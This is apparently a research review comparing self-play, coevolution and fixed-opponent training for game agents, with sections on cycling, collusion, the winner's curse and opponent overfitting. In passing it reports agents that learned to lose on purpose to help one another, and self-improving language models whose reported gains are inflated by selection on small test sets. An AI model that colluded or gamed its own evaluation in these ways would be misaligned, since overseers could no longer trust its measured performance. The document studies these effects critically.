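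Evolved agents also outnumbered outside programs in the tournament, with twelve from the in-population runs alone and only six outside programs. The field included agents related to the strong agent, so training against it was partly preparation for the tournament. This may be why the agents trained on it fell so little short of expectation. In-population agents may have benefited in the same way. Results against the four competition entries alone would help to settle this, but Miernik and Kowalski give only averages over the full field.

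Each genome had four in-population runs, but the paper doesn't give the number of fixed-opponent runs. The six-point gap could shrink or grow with more runs. The standard deviations of the tournament averages, 14 to 19 points, don't help much in judging the gap because they mix differences between opponents with differences between runs.

In-population evolution did as well as or better than evolution against a fixed opponent, with about half as many games per generation. Fifty agents playing 10,000 games each against a fixed opponent need 500,000 games, while the in-population scheme needs 245,000 because each game counts toward both agents' scores.

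The abstract and the methods section describe different algorithms for the in-population scheme. According to the abstract, agents played "the best individual from the previous population", so all agents in a generation faced the same opponent, which changed with each generation. In the methods section, every pair in the current population plays each other. The number of games given there fits only the all-pairs scheme, so the experiments probably used that one. The 2022 conference version has the same discrepancy.

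### Does training on an opponent at least help to beat that opponent?

In the card game, training against the strong agent gave little advantage against that agent. Agents trained this way won 39%, 34% and 37% of their games against it with the linear, binary-tree and general-tree genomes. The in-population agents won 41%, 38% and 35% against the group of closely related agents that the strong agent came from. The strong agent was slightly better than that group's average, and correcting for this with the odds formula lowers the in-population scores to about 38%, 35% and 33%. Training on the strong agent for 50 generations therefore gained roughly one percentage point on average.

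In Big 2, agents trained only against the bot Smart appeared to be at a disadvantage even when playing Smart. Patwa's full experiment compared three sets of training opponents, using two learning algorithms. PPO adjusts the probabilities of moves directly, while Monte Carlo Q learns to predict the final score after each move. The test opponents were Smart, a random bot, and Greedy, which plays its weakest legal combination.

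| Training opponents | PPO vs random | PPO vs Greedy | PPO vs Smart | Monte Carlo Q vs Smart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| Current and earlier selves | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% | 28.8% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% | 29.9% |

Current self-play scored highest in every column, including both columns for Smart, but it also provided training data from all four seats instead of one. Training against a mixture of current and earlier selves partly controls for this, because the seats held by earlier selves provided no data. Against Smart, the mixture scored 2.8 points more than Smart-only training with PPO and 1.1 points less with Monte Carlo Q. Both gaps could be due to chance in 1,000 test games, so the extra data may account for much of current self-play's advantage.

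Tuning could also explain self-play's advantage with PPO. PPO training included a bonus for keeping the choice of moves varied. Patwa tried three sizes of bonus in self-play and used the most successful one to compare opponents. Without the bonus, the self-play agent won 37.1% of its games against Smart, slightly less than the agent trained on Smart. Patwa reports no similar search for Smart-only training, for which a different bonus might have worked better. With Monte Carlo Q, which did not use the bonus, current self-play's advantage over Smart-only training was 2.6 points, with a standard error of 2.1.

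Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, found a similar result in Go on a small board. They evolved one set of networks against the program GNU Go. Separately, they evolved two populations against each other, with one trying to play well in general and the other trying to exploit the first population's weaknesses. The coevolved networks could beat GNU Go after 5 generations, while the networks trained on GNU Go needed 18.

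The best networks from the first 40 generations of each run then played a tournament with GNU Go. The networks trained on GNU Go stopped improving once they could beat it, as expected when further improvement no longer affects selection. The coevolved networks kept winning more games and, from about the seventh generation, beat all the networks trained on GNU Go. These results come from one typical run of each kind, and Lubberts and Miikkulainen measured training in generations, which may not contain equal numbers of games. GNU Go was also a poor measure of playing strength. It was apparently not designed for such small boards, and human players could still beat the evolved networks fairly easily.

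In one case, training on the test opponent did produce the stronger players. *Evolution of Neural Networks to Play the Game of Dots-and-Boxes* (Weaver and Bossomaier, 1996) describes networks evolved to play a pencil-and-paper game in which players take turns joining dots and score a point for each box they complete. One population trained against a random player and another against a player that completes a box whenever it can. In two others, the networks played only each other.

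Against the random player, the best network trained on it won nearly nine games in ten. The better of the two coevolved populations learned faster and won slightly more, just over nine in ten. Against the box-completing player, the population trained on it was clearly the best, about twice as successful as the better coevolved population, but it had also specialized. It improved less than any other population against the random player, which loses to the box-completing player in 99.6% of games.

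The difference may depend on how strong the population became relative to the test opponent. The coevolved or self-play agents surpassed the random player in Dots-and-Boxes, GNU Go on the small board and Smart in Big 2, and each time they also outperformed the agents trained against that opponent. No population came close to matching the box-completing player, and training against that player may have rewarded skills that weak networks rarely needed against each other. Legends of Code and Magic fits this explanation less well, because its strong agent remained stronger than all the agents trained against it, yet training against it brought little benefit.

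### The way a population chooses its games

Playing other members of the population is not enough to produce good players. In Dots-and-Boxes, the two coevolved populations differed greatly. The one in which all 100 networks played each other improved by only about one game in ten against the random player and not at all against the box-completing player.

The successful population used fitness sharing, which divides the reward for beating an opponent among all the agents that beat it. In each generation, Weaver and Bossomaier picked a quarter of the population as opponents, and each opponent played a randomly chosen third of the population. The networks that beat an opponent shared up to 33 points. A network earned a large reward for beating an opponent that few others could beat, which preserved unusual styles of play.

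Weaver and Bossomaier attribute the failure of the full round robin to a lack of variety and to the number of games it required. Each generation took 9,900 games, compared with 1,650 for the population with fitness sharing and 2,000 for training against a fixed player. They plotted progress against games played, so the round-robin population had far fewer generations in which to improve.

The coevolved population also had much weaker selection. The number of offspring was proportional to fitness, and the average score in a round robin is always half the maximum, so even a network that won every match could expect only twice the average number of offspring. In the populations with a fixed opponent, Weaver and Bossomaier rescaled the scores so that the best network contributed 10% of the next generation, or ten times the average, but they did not rescale the coevolved scores. The poor result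 may therefore reflect the way they converted wins into offspring as much as the choice of opponents. It does not show that round robins fail in general, and Miernik and Kowalski's best linear agents apparently came from one.

Fitness sharing mattered in Go as well. Lubberts and Miikkulainen set an agent's fitness to

$$f_i = \sum_{l \in L_i} \frac{1}{N_l}$$

where *L*ᵢ is the set of opponents that agent *i* beat and *N*ₗ is the number of times opponent *l* lost. An agent that is alone in beating an opponent earns a full point for it, while one of twenty winners earns a twentieth. They also chose opponents that differed in whom they could beat, and they added some champions from earlier generations.

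With all three techniques, the networks needed an average of 7 generations to beat GNU Go. Without the earlier champions they needed 12, without the selection of varied opponents 20, and without fitness sharing 29. The run trained on GNU Go needed 18, so coevolution without fitness sharing was slower than training on the program. Coevolution's advantage over a fixed opponent in this experiment therefore depended on these techniques.

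The group that evolved Tron players trained agents against a mixture of fixed and changing opponents. Of the 25 opponents, 15 stayed the same because they had the best records against people. In another set-up, all 25 changed every generation. The group tested agents from both set-ups against 90 agents that had survived an earlier selection by results against people. Agents trained against the mixture leveled off at a win rate of about 50%, while those trained only against changing opponents reached about 65%.

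Players trained against a larger set of 100 changing opponents reached 50% after 80 generations instead of 140, but they also stopped improving at 65% and needed four times as many games per generation. The number of opponents therefore made little difference to the final level. However, the mixture had both more fixed opponents and fewer new ones, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The 50% was to be expected, because the test agents came from a system with the same mixture. The Tron group saw its result as support for *Competitive Environments Evolve Better Solutions for Complex Tasks* (Angeline and Pollack, 1993), in which coevolved Tic-Tac-Toe players outperformed those evolved against fixed experts.

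Adding fixed opponents to training does not always produce weaker players. In Ananda Kumar's Exploding Kittens league, the agents that faced fixed opponents most often in training did best against every outside opponent.

### Comparisons with language models

Language models learn from the text of their own games, so the choice of opponent also affects which examples they see. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately against a random player, a search program at six strengths, and itself. Self-play gave the highest average win rate against their four test opponents. It also produced the most training examples and the most even balance of good and bad moves. Very weak and very strong opponents led to repetitive games.

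One experiment tested whether the amount of data explained the result. It resampled the moves from games against the weakest version of the search program until there were as many as in self-play. The model trained on this larger set did noticeably worse than before. When the numbers of good and bad moves were also matched, its win rate fell by another 3%. This rules out a simple shortage of examples, but resampling only repeats old positions. Playing more games against the same opponent would have been a better test, because it would have added new ones.

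In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on simple games, mainly to improve their reasoning, and tested them on mathematics and other problems as well as games. Training against a random player led to collapse. Training against either of two fixed language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, helped at first, but the gains leveled off. Self-play did better than training against either fixed model.

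Liu and colleagues' test results are stronger evidence for self-play than the training win rates they offer as confirmation. The model trained against Gemini won none of its games against Gemini at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. Over the same period, the self-play model won between 51% and 52% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. They conclude that the Gemini-trained model was exploiting Gemini and the self-play model was still learning. But a rising win rate against Gemini could equally come from better general play, and a model that had almost stopped improving would also win about half its games against a recent copy of itself.

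## How can agents get worse while their win rate against each other holds steady?

A learner that wins 51% of its games against a recent copy of itself may be improving slowly, staying the same or losing skills. In all of these cases, the average win rate inside a population stays near 50%, because one member's win is another's loss. Researchers who evolve agents against one another have named several problems that can occur while the win rate stays steady.

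### Everyone improves and no score moves

Suppose two equally strong populations play each other and both gain 10 rating points per generation. After forty generations, each is 400 points stronger. Under the Elo model, agents from either population would win 91% of their games against the original agents, but the two populations would still win 50% against each other. If both had lost 400 points instead, their win rate against each other would also be 50%, and the original agents would beat them 91% of the time.

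This is the Red Queen effect, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in place. Miconi's 2007 thesis on progress in evolution, *The Road to Everywhere*, traces the idea to the biologist Leigh Van Valen. In 1973 Van Valen found that a group of species is about as likely to die out late in its history as early on. He proposed that competitors' adaptations cancel out a species' own improvements. Dawkins and Krebs later suggested that modern predators may be no better at catching modern prey than their ancestors were at catching theirs, yet might massacre the prey of the Eocene.

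The Red Queen effect only hides whether the agents are improving. If they are, games against the founders will show it. In the other failures, improvement stops or reverses.

### Cycling and forgetting

Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, evolved two populations of twenty rock-paper-scissors players. Three numbers set each player's chances of choosing Rock, Paper or Scissors, and its fitness came from games against every member of the other population. The best strategy is to choose each move a third of the time, since no opponent can beat that on average.

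The populations cycled through the three moves instead of settling on random play. At generation 120 of a typical run, the best player in population B always chose Paper. Within five generations, Scissors dominated among the best players in population A. B then converged on Rock, and by generation 140 the best player in A chose Paper 90% of the time. B moved to Scissors, A moved to Rock, and by about generation 165 B was back at Paper. Each change improved play against the opponents at the time. But a player that always chooses Paper loses every bout to one that always chooses Scissors, so evolution had produced players much easier to beat than one choosing at random.

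According to Simione and Nolfi (2019), the most common outcome of competitive coevolution experiments up to that time was this kind of limit cycle, in which populations repeatedly abandon and rediscover similar strategies.

A single learner's strategy can also cycle. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, trained a network against its current self in ten-round matches of rock-paper-scissors. They saved 100 versions during training and played them all against each other. Each version tended to beat the one just before it, but its results against older versions swung between winning and losing. A network trained against its whole history beat most of its earlier versions. These results come from one run per method, with only 30 games per pair of versions, so the standard error of each pair's win rate is about 9 percentage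 points. However, the swings extended over many neighboring versions, which sampling noise would not produce.

As a group, the saved versions from the cycling run were about as strong as those from the other methods. Hernandez and colleagues suggest this is because the group included players of Rock, Paper and Scissors, whose strategies can be combined to make almost any other in this game. The saved copies could still play these strategies after the learner had forgotten them.

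Agents can also lose abilities without cycling back to old strategies. Miconi evolved two populations of simulated creatures that competed for control of a cube, scoring each creature only against the other population's current champion. In one run, the second population's champion at about generation 110 could beat all 50 champions he sampled from the first population, including later ones. Soon afterwards, a creature that did slightly better against the current opponent replaced it. The first population then evolved a counter-strategy that beat the replacement but would have lost to the old champion.

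### One side wins everything

Selection stopped among Cartlidge and Bullock's strings of zeros and ones when one population won every contest. This is called disengagement, and it also happened in a second version of their rock-paper-scissors experiment, in which each player was a small program that chose its next move based on the opponent's last one. By generation 48, every player in population A was choosing Scissors and every player in population B was choosing Rock.

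In this case, a single mutation could restart selection, because a mutant in A that chose Paper would win and one that chose Rock would draw. In a harder game, the losing side may need several changes at once. Until they occur, both sides can get worse, as the strings did, while the score between them stays at 100% to 0%.

Miconi never met disengagement with his creatures, because their scores were graded and even hopeless losers differed a little.

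### Settling for mediocre play

Suppose every member of a chess population plays the same opening and knows the usual replies. A better opening exists, but it works only with a follow-up that no member knows. A mutant that tries the opening without the follow-up loses, and a mutant that knows only the follow-up never gets to use it. The population can stay like this indefinitely with an average win rate of 50%, even if an outsider with a different opening could beat every member.

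Researchers call this a mediocre stable state or collusion. "Collusion" better fits cases where the players' habits protect one another, such as the Pokémon agents that learned to lose on purpose with one team and win with the other. Unlike a cycling population, a population in this state may pass a test against its own ancestors, since it can have improved steadily before it stopped improving.

### Progress against which opponents?

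Miconi argues that much of the confusion about coevolution comes from using the word "progress" for different things. To decide whether new agents are better than their ancestors, an experimenter has to test both against the same opponents, and the choice of opponents determines which kind of progress is measured.

| Kind of progress | New agents do better than their ancestors against | How to test for it |
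|---|---|---|
| Local | Current opponents | Games against the current generation |
| Historical | All opponents the run has produced so far | Ancestor plots and master tournaments |
| Global | All possible opponents | Games against agents from independent runs |

A new agent can beat its ancestor directly and still be worse overall. Miconi imagines an agent A that beats everyone except Z, while Z beats A but loses to everyone else. A direct match would rank Z above A, but hardly anyone would want evolution to replace A with Z.

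Selecting agents by their fitness within the population directly produces only local progress. The rock-paper-scissors runs made local progress at nearly every step but no historical progress over a full cycle. Historical progress does not guarantee global progress either, because a run may never produce the opponents that would expose a weakness. Global progress is impossible to measure exactly in all but small games, because it would require playing every possible opponent.

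### Ancestor plots and master tournaments

In 1995 Cliff and Miller introduced the plot of current individuals against ancestral opponents (CIAO). The experimenter saves the best agent of each generation, has it play the best agents from all earlier generations, and shades one cell of a triangular grid to show each result. If agents improve steadily, each one does better the older its opponent is, so the shading changes smoothly. Regular cycling produces diagonal bands, because each agent beats its recent opponents, loses to somewhat older ones and beats still older ones.

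Real plots are rarely this clear. Of the 22 published plots that Cartlidge and Bullock found, eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular patchwork of blocks and lines that they call tartan. None had regular bands. Some researchers had taken tartan plots as evidence of cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock produced one from a population that was cycling irregularly, but also produced a similar one after switching off selection and letting players reproduce at random.

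To tell the two apart, they marked every generation in which the best player in B mostly chose Rock or the best player in A mostly chose Paper. Rock in B was always followed by Paper in A under selection, but there was no such sequence under random reproduction. This test worked because everyone knows which moves beat which in rock-paper-scissors. In a game like Go, the experimenter would first have to work out what the strategies are.

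A master tournament, which Nolfi and Floreano introduced in 1998, also includes opponents from later generations and so fills the whole square. The champion heatmaps in the Legends of Code and Magic study did the same. A full tournament between two populations over 500 generations takes 250,000 pairings. Miconi used only every tenth generation, which cut this to 2,500 and made the large patterns easier to see.

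Later opponents are a somewhat harder test because the agent has never met them. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, treat good results against them as a sign of global progress. They ran master tournaments for 40 runs of simulated predator and prey robots, using four algorithms designed to prevent cycling. Later robots generally did better than earlier ones against both past and future opponents, but three of the four algorithms also had periods of decline. Each plot averages ten runs, so declines at different times in different runs would partly cancel out, and individual runs may have been less steady than they look in the plots.

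### Opponents from independent runs

Miconi compares judging global progress from a single run to testing a classifier on its own training data. In a master tournament, the agent's lineage evolved against half of the opponents, and the other half descend from those. He recommends using champions from separate runs as opponents, since they have not influenced each other's evolution.

His own creatures show how much difference this makes. Three champions from one population, at generation 110 and at about generations 340 and 360, had perfect records against the sampled opponents in their run. Against champions from all the other populations in two runs, the two later champions came close to the maximum of 150 wins, while the earlier one won far fewer. The ranking of whole populations could also reverse. One population in the second run had several champions with perfect records against their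 rivals, while its counterpart in the first run had none. When he pooled the opponents, the first-run population did much better from about generation 100 onward.

Two runs are a small sample, and opponents from independent runs still come from the same algorithm and the same kind of genome. If that algorithm never finds a certain strategy, none of the runs will test agents against it.

### A self-play run that fell below random play

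In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two learners, Pink and Green, to compete for tiles on a ten-by-ten grid. On each of 250 steps, an agent either moves and claims the tile it lands on, or locks its current tile so the opponent cannot take it. The agent with more tiles at the end wins. The game favors neither side, as two random players each won about half of 1,000 games.

Pink and Green had separate networks and trained at the same time using PPO. After 84,000 episodes, the first version won only 26.8% of its games against a random player. Singh traced this to five mistakes in the program. In one, the program gave a bonus on every step for all the tiles locked so far, which far outweighed the other rewards. In another, it picked the winner by comparing total rewards instead of counting tiles.

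With these mistakes fixed, Pink won 73.5% of its games against the random player at episode 8,000 but only 21.6% at episode 12,000. The random player was a held-out opponent that took no part in this training. Pink's win rate against Green stayed near 50% throughout, so the decline wasn't visible from that figure alone.

Singh calls this competitive overfitting, meaning that each learner adapted to the other's habits and lost the ability to play anyone else. That is plausible, but the paper also describes the outcome as a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only its own. If doing better means winning more, the outcome was not an equilibrium, because Green was winning about half its games against Pink and could have won more than three-quarters by moving at random. In an even game like this one, an equilibrium strategy wins at least half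 the time against any opponent, counting a draw as half a win.

The reward may help explain why Green did not learn this. An agent received 1 point for winning, 0.1 for each tile gained and 0.5 for each new lock, so two locks were worth as much as a win. Both learners could have drifted toward collecting locks at the expense of winning. An agent trained without any reward for winning still beat the random player in 87.1% of games, which is evidence against this explanation. But that agent had also played the random player in training, so the result does not rule the explanation out.

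### What mixing in a random player achieved

To remedy this, Singh replaced Green with a random player in 20% of episodes. After 12,000 episodes, ten runs with different random seeds averaged 77.1% against the random player, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. Individual runs ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%.

Singh describes this as restoring generalization, but by then Pink had trained against the random player in about 2,400 episodes. The 77.1% therefore shows only that Pink could learn to beat an opponent it regularly trained against. Singh could have tested each Pink on new opponents by having it play the Greens from the other nine runs.

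The collapse is also documented in only one run. Singh uses a significance test to compare the ten mixed runs with 21.6%, and concludes that differences between seeds cannot explain the improvement. The test treats 21.6% as exact, although another run of ordinary self-play might have ended elsewhere. If ordinary runs vary about as much as the mixed ones, the gap of 55 points is still around four standard deviations, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But one run is not enough to show how often self-play collapses like this, or whether Pink would have recovered with more training.

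Singh also removed the fixes one at a time, in one run each.

| Version | Win rate against the random player |
|---|---|
| All fixes, average of ten seeds | 77.1% |
| All fixes, the seed used for the versions below | 93.9% |
| No reward for winning | 87.1% |
| No random player in training (the run that collapsed) | 21.6% |
| Inputs not scaled to a common range | 12.6% |
| Simpler method of crediting early moves | 9.6% |

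The last two versions still trained against the random player in a fifth of their episodes, yet they lost to it about nine times in ten. Including an opponent in some training episodes therefore doesn't guarantee good results even against that opponent.

In the version with unscaled inputs, Pink's training win rate reached 97% to 100% by episode 8,400, which would normally look like rapid improvement. Singh interprets it as a faster form of the same overfitting. It could also be disengagement, where Green is too weak to test Pink.

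Across the ten mixed runs, Pink's overall win rate in training correlated at 0.47 with its win rate against the random player. Singh concludes that the training figure is a noisy but useful guide. With only ten runs, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in six. Singh does not specify whether the training figure also counts the episodes against the random player. If it does, some correlation would be automatic.

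### When only the weakest founders disappear

Regular games against a fixed panel would have exposed Pink's collapse. But a rising average against a panel does not prove that evolution has produced anything new. If the weakest founders die out, the average rises even if no agent plays better.

Chong and colleagues built their experiment around this problem. They started with twelve prompts of one or two sentences, each describing a style of negotiator, such as a hard-liner or someone who splits the difference. The agents bargained over a patent, a territory and a staffing decision, and each side placed a different private value on each item. In every generation, two new prompts joined the population and two were removed. The prompts that scored worst against their current rivals were the most likely to be removed. Chong and colleagues measured progress against a frozen panel of six of the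 original prompts, but those results did not affect selection.

They write the expected change in the population's average panel score, θ̄, in one generation as

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \frac{k}{N}\left[\mathbb{E}[\tau(\theta_d-\theta_b)] + \mu - \frac{2}{N+1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,\theta)\right]$$

*N* is the population size and *k* is the number of agents replaced. A new agent starts from a recipient with panel score θ_b and takes a fraction τ of its behavior from a donor with score θ_d. The term μ is the average effect of rewriting a prompt, whichever agent is the donor. The last term is the effect of elimination, where *r* is an agent's rank in the population, with 1 the best.

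Suppose that the children inherit nothing useful, so the first two terms are zero, and that the twelve founders' panel scores are evenly spaced from 0.76 down to 0.54. If the founders rank in the same order within the population, the covariance is about −0.24, and elimination alone raises the average by about 0.006 in the first generation. The gain shrinks as the population becomes more uniform, and the average cannot exceed 0.76, the best founder's score.

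Chong and colleagues therefore count a run as successful only if its final average beats the best founder's score. Each of the twelve founders played only six panel matches at the start of a run, so their scores were noisy, and the highest ranged from 0.737 to 0.880 across nine runs with the same founders. Chong and colleagues pooled the runs to get 54 matches per founder and used the best pooled score, 0.771, as the threshold.

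The experiment compared three ways of merging prompts. In each, the donor contributed sample replies from a few bargaining situations. Tactic append used a language model to turn these replies into short rules, then added the rules to the end of the recipient's prompt. Template append pasted in the replies themselves. In free rewrite, the model was shown the replies and wrote a whole new prompt. Each method had three runs of 40 generations.

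| Merge method | Starting average | Final average | Final average of each run | Runs above 0.771 | Average gain of child over recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic append | 0.65 | 0.850 | 0.838, 0.852, 0.858 | 3 of 3 | +0.028 |
| Template append | 0.65 | 0.835 | 0.836, 0.818, 0.852 | 3 of 3 | +0.011 |
| Free rewrite | 0.66 | 0.738 | 0.757, 0.718, 0.739 | 0 of 3 | −0.001 |

Free rewrite's children were no better than the prompts they came from, so the rise of about eight percentage points in its average came from removing weak agents. A graph of the average would still look like progress.

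Chong and colleagues separately tested whether children behaved more like their donors. They put each agent in eight scripted bargaining situations and placed the child on a scale from 0, behaving like the recipient, to 1, behaving like the donor. When they asked for 30% of the donor's behavior, tactic append moved the child 0.33 further toward the donor than a merge that asked for none, while free rewrite moved it 0.10 further. Template append moved it 0.35 further at first but 0.23 when they repeated the measurement, and these results were too inconsistent for it to pass. Among children sampled during evolution, the movement was 0.19 for tactic append, 0.17 for template append and zero for free rewrite.

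The test correctly predicted the outcomes in evolution for tactic append, which passed, and free rewrite, which failed. Two correct predictions are little reason to trust it, especially since template append succeeded in evolution without passing. A fourth method, which rewrote part of the prompt and kept the rest word for word, also passed but was not tried in evolution.

The experiment does not show that the donor's skill caused the improvement. Both successful methods keep adding text to the prompt, and negotiation advice from a weak or randomly chosen donor might have helped as well, but the experiment did not test this. It also did not include a comparison with agents selected against a fixed opponent, so it does not show which kind of training works better. All the results come from one small language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, playing one bargaining game.

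Because the panel consisted of founders, it tested for historical progress, not global progress. Agents could have become good at bargaining with those six prompts and their descendants without improving against unfamiliar opponents. The successful populations also lost much of their variety, which left the survivors with few different opponents to learn from. By generation 40, between five and ten of the twelve agents in each population were copies of another agent, compared with one to three under free rewrite.

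## How much of a high score comes from learning the test opponent?

Chong and colleagues did not use their panel to select prompts, so selection did not reward prompts for exploiting how the panel's members bargained. If an experimenter instead uses the same opponent to select agents and to report results, tricks that work only on that opponent count as skill.

*Automatically Reinforcing a Game AI* (2016) calls this overfitting. One example is the binary-tree card players that beat the weak program but lost to most others.

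*Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that trained only against a baseline player. Over 20 matches it beat the baseline by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1, but it lost by 14.3 to 0.7 to an agent with the same settings that also trained by self-play. The researchers had hoped that practicing on randomized sequences from a learned model of the game would prepare the first agent for unfamiliar styles. The self-play agent had beaten the baseline by a smaller margin, so general strength alone cannot explain both results, though losing to one strong opponent doesn't prove overfitting.

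An agent can overfit to its training opponent even when that opponent plays perfectly. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017) uses an attacker-defender game whose optimal strategy is known. Defenders trained against an optimal attacker did well against it but failed against a different attacker that is theoretically easier to beat. Many of the positions a weaker attacker creates probably never come up in training against an optimal one.

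### The best of many noisy scores

A high score can also come from luck. Suppose 100 agents each play 20 games against a fixed opponent, with a 50% chance of winning each game. On average, the best of them wins 15.5 games, or 77%, and there is an 88% chance that at least one wins 15 or more. Over 20 new games, that best agent's expected score is 50%.

For *K* equally good agents with a true win rate of *p* and *n* games each, the expected best score is roughly

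$$p + \kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where κ_K is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four agents and 2.51 for 100. With 1,000 games each, the best of the 100 agents would still score about 54%.

In *Efficient Evolutionary Methods for Game Agent Optimisation*, the best of 288 settings averaged 0.6 over 100 games. If every setting had a true win rate of 50%, the best would score about 0.64 by luck alone, so the 0.6 doesn't show that any setting could win more than half its games.

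This bias is called the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured it in language models that rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions and solving math problems. In each generation, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test items. By the end, the score on those items exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

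Reported improvement can be entirely illusory when the starting point is already good. When Hu and Tang started from competent instructions, the average reported gains in the planned runs with 16 items were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

Zeng and colleagues found much the same when they re-evaluated every version from sixteen runs of two prompt-evolution methods, using eight trials per task instead of one. The scores that the methods used for selection rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points over a run, but the change in the re-evaluated scores was between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

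Some experimenters retest an agent before trusting its score. In *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019), the current best agent of each playing style played another 100 games whenever a new agent challenged it. The extra games reveal when the incumbent's earlier score was lucky, but a challenger can still take the incumbent's place with one lucky score and keep it until the next challenge.

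Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a new version, but none improved the final held-out results over whole runs. Testing the first and latest versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain and took about a tenth of the resources used for the search. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### More games or more opponents?

New games against the same opponent remove luck from the score but leave in whatever the agent has learned about that opponent. A simple model separates the two. Suppose the candidates' general skill has a standard deviation of *g*, and each candidate also has an advantage or disadvantage specific to each opponent, with a standard deviation of *s*. If every candidate plays *n* games against each of *m* opponents, the variance of their scores is approximately

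$$g^2 + \frac{s^2}{m} + \frac{p(1-p)}{mn}$$

The terms represent general skill, opponent-specific advantages and luck. If all three are independent and normally distributed, each term's share of the variance equals its expected share of the winner's lead over the average candidate.

If 100 candidates average 50%, with *g* = 5 points and *s* = 10 points, and each plays 100 games against one opponent, the best scores about 81%. Of its 31-point lead over the average, about 5 points come from general skill, 20 from skill specific to that opponent and 5 from luck. The table shows how this changes with the number of opponents and games.

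| Opponents | Games against each | Winner's score in selection | In new games against the same opponents | Against other opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 81% | 76% | 55% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 78% | 78% | 56% |
| 5 | 20 | 71% | 63% | 57% |
| 20 | 5 | 69% | 60% | 58% |

Playing ten times as many games against the single opponent removes nearly all the luck but barely improves the choice of agent. Spreading the original 100 games over 20 opponents produces the lowest selection score and the strongest agent. An experimenter who knew each agent's general skill would pick one that wins about 63% of its games.

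The numbers are invented and cover a single round of selection. Over many rounds, opponent-specific advantages can accumulate, unlike luck, because a child inherits them from its parent.

### Capture-the-flag programs against seen and unseen opponents

In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared three systems against opponents that the evolving agents had faced and opponents they had not. The game was Maritime Capture the Flag, in which two teams of three play for ten minutes on a 160-by-80-meter field. A team scores 0.1 points for grabbing the enemy flag and 1 more point for carrying it to one of its own corners. A player tagged in enemy territory has to go back and restart.

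Each agent was a Python program of 500 to 1,700 lines that controlled a team. The three systems gave a language model a program and feedback on its results, and the model wrote a new version. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve scored programs against a fixed set of opponents, while FAMOU changed its opponents during the run. Each system ran three times with each of two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash, for 400 iterations per run.

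The final test used five training opponents and five held-out ones, with 20 games against each. Li and colleagues report some of the win rates against training opponents, and the others can be calculated from the overall and held-out win rates.

| System | Language model | Seen opponents | Unseen opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek | 74.3% | 61.7% | 12.6 |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek | 78.0% | 34.2% | 43.8 |
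| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek | 68.8% | 31.2% | 37.6 |
| FAMOU | Gemini | 77.6% | 53.0% | 24.6 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini | 52.3% | 33.5% | 18.8 |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini | 45.2% | 26.2% | 19.0 |

With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve ranked first against seen opponents, but FAMOU led it by 27.5 points against unseen ones. That gap is about five times the standard error implied by the variation between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain it, even with only three runs each.

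A gap can come partly from one set of opponents being easier, rather than entirely from overfitting. The seen set included the game's built-in "hard" bot, which Li and colleagues' handwritten programs already beat in 85% to 100% of games. If the evolved programs beat it every time, FAMOU averaged 67.9% against the other four seen opponents and ShinkaEvolve 72.5%, which would leave gaps of 6 and 38 points. The easy bot could therefore explain half of FAMOU's gap but little of ShinkaEvolve's.

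The other four seen opponents match the descriptions of the handwritten programs that the evolution started from. If they are the same programs, the language model began by rewriting its opponents' code, which would have made their weaknesses easier to find. But an appendix describes a single simple program as the starting point for every experiment, so it isn't clear how much this helped.

With Gemini, FAMOU's scores on seen and unseen opponents differed more than those of the other two systems. It still scored 19.5 points higher than ShinkaEvolve on unseen opponents, but its lead on seen opponents was 25 points. Li and colleagues conclude that changing the opponents reduces overfitting. The DeepSeek results support this, while the Gemini results suggest only that FAMOU found better programs.

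### How FAMOU changes its opponents

When FAMOU finds a new best program, it adds that program to the opponents with a high weight. Li and colleagues call this evaluator co-evolution. Later candidates have to do well against the added programs as well as the original five opponents, so a trick that works only on those five counts for less. In the model above, this increases *m*, the number of opponents. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) reports that in the programming game Core War, programs evolved against a growing history of opponents became more robust.

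A candidate's fitness is a weighted average of its results:

$$F(c) = \sum_i w_i \cdot \text{metric}(c, o_i)$$

The metric for opponent *o*ᵢ is either the win rate or the average score divided by five, capped at 1. The weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1.

FAMOU also doubles the weight of the opponent that its current champion beats least often, and shrinks the other weights to compensate. With five equally weighted opponents, the hardest one goes from 20% to 40% of the score, and the others drop to 15% each. If the same opponent were still the hardest, a second doubling would raise its weight to 80%, and fitness would again depend mainly on one opponent. The formula has no cap, so a third doubling would give a weight of 160%.

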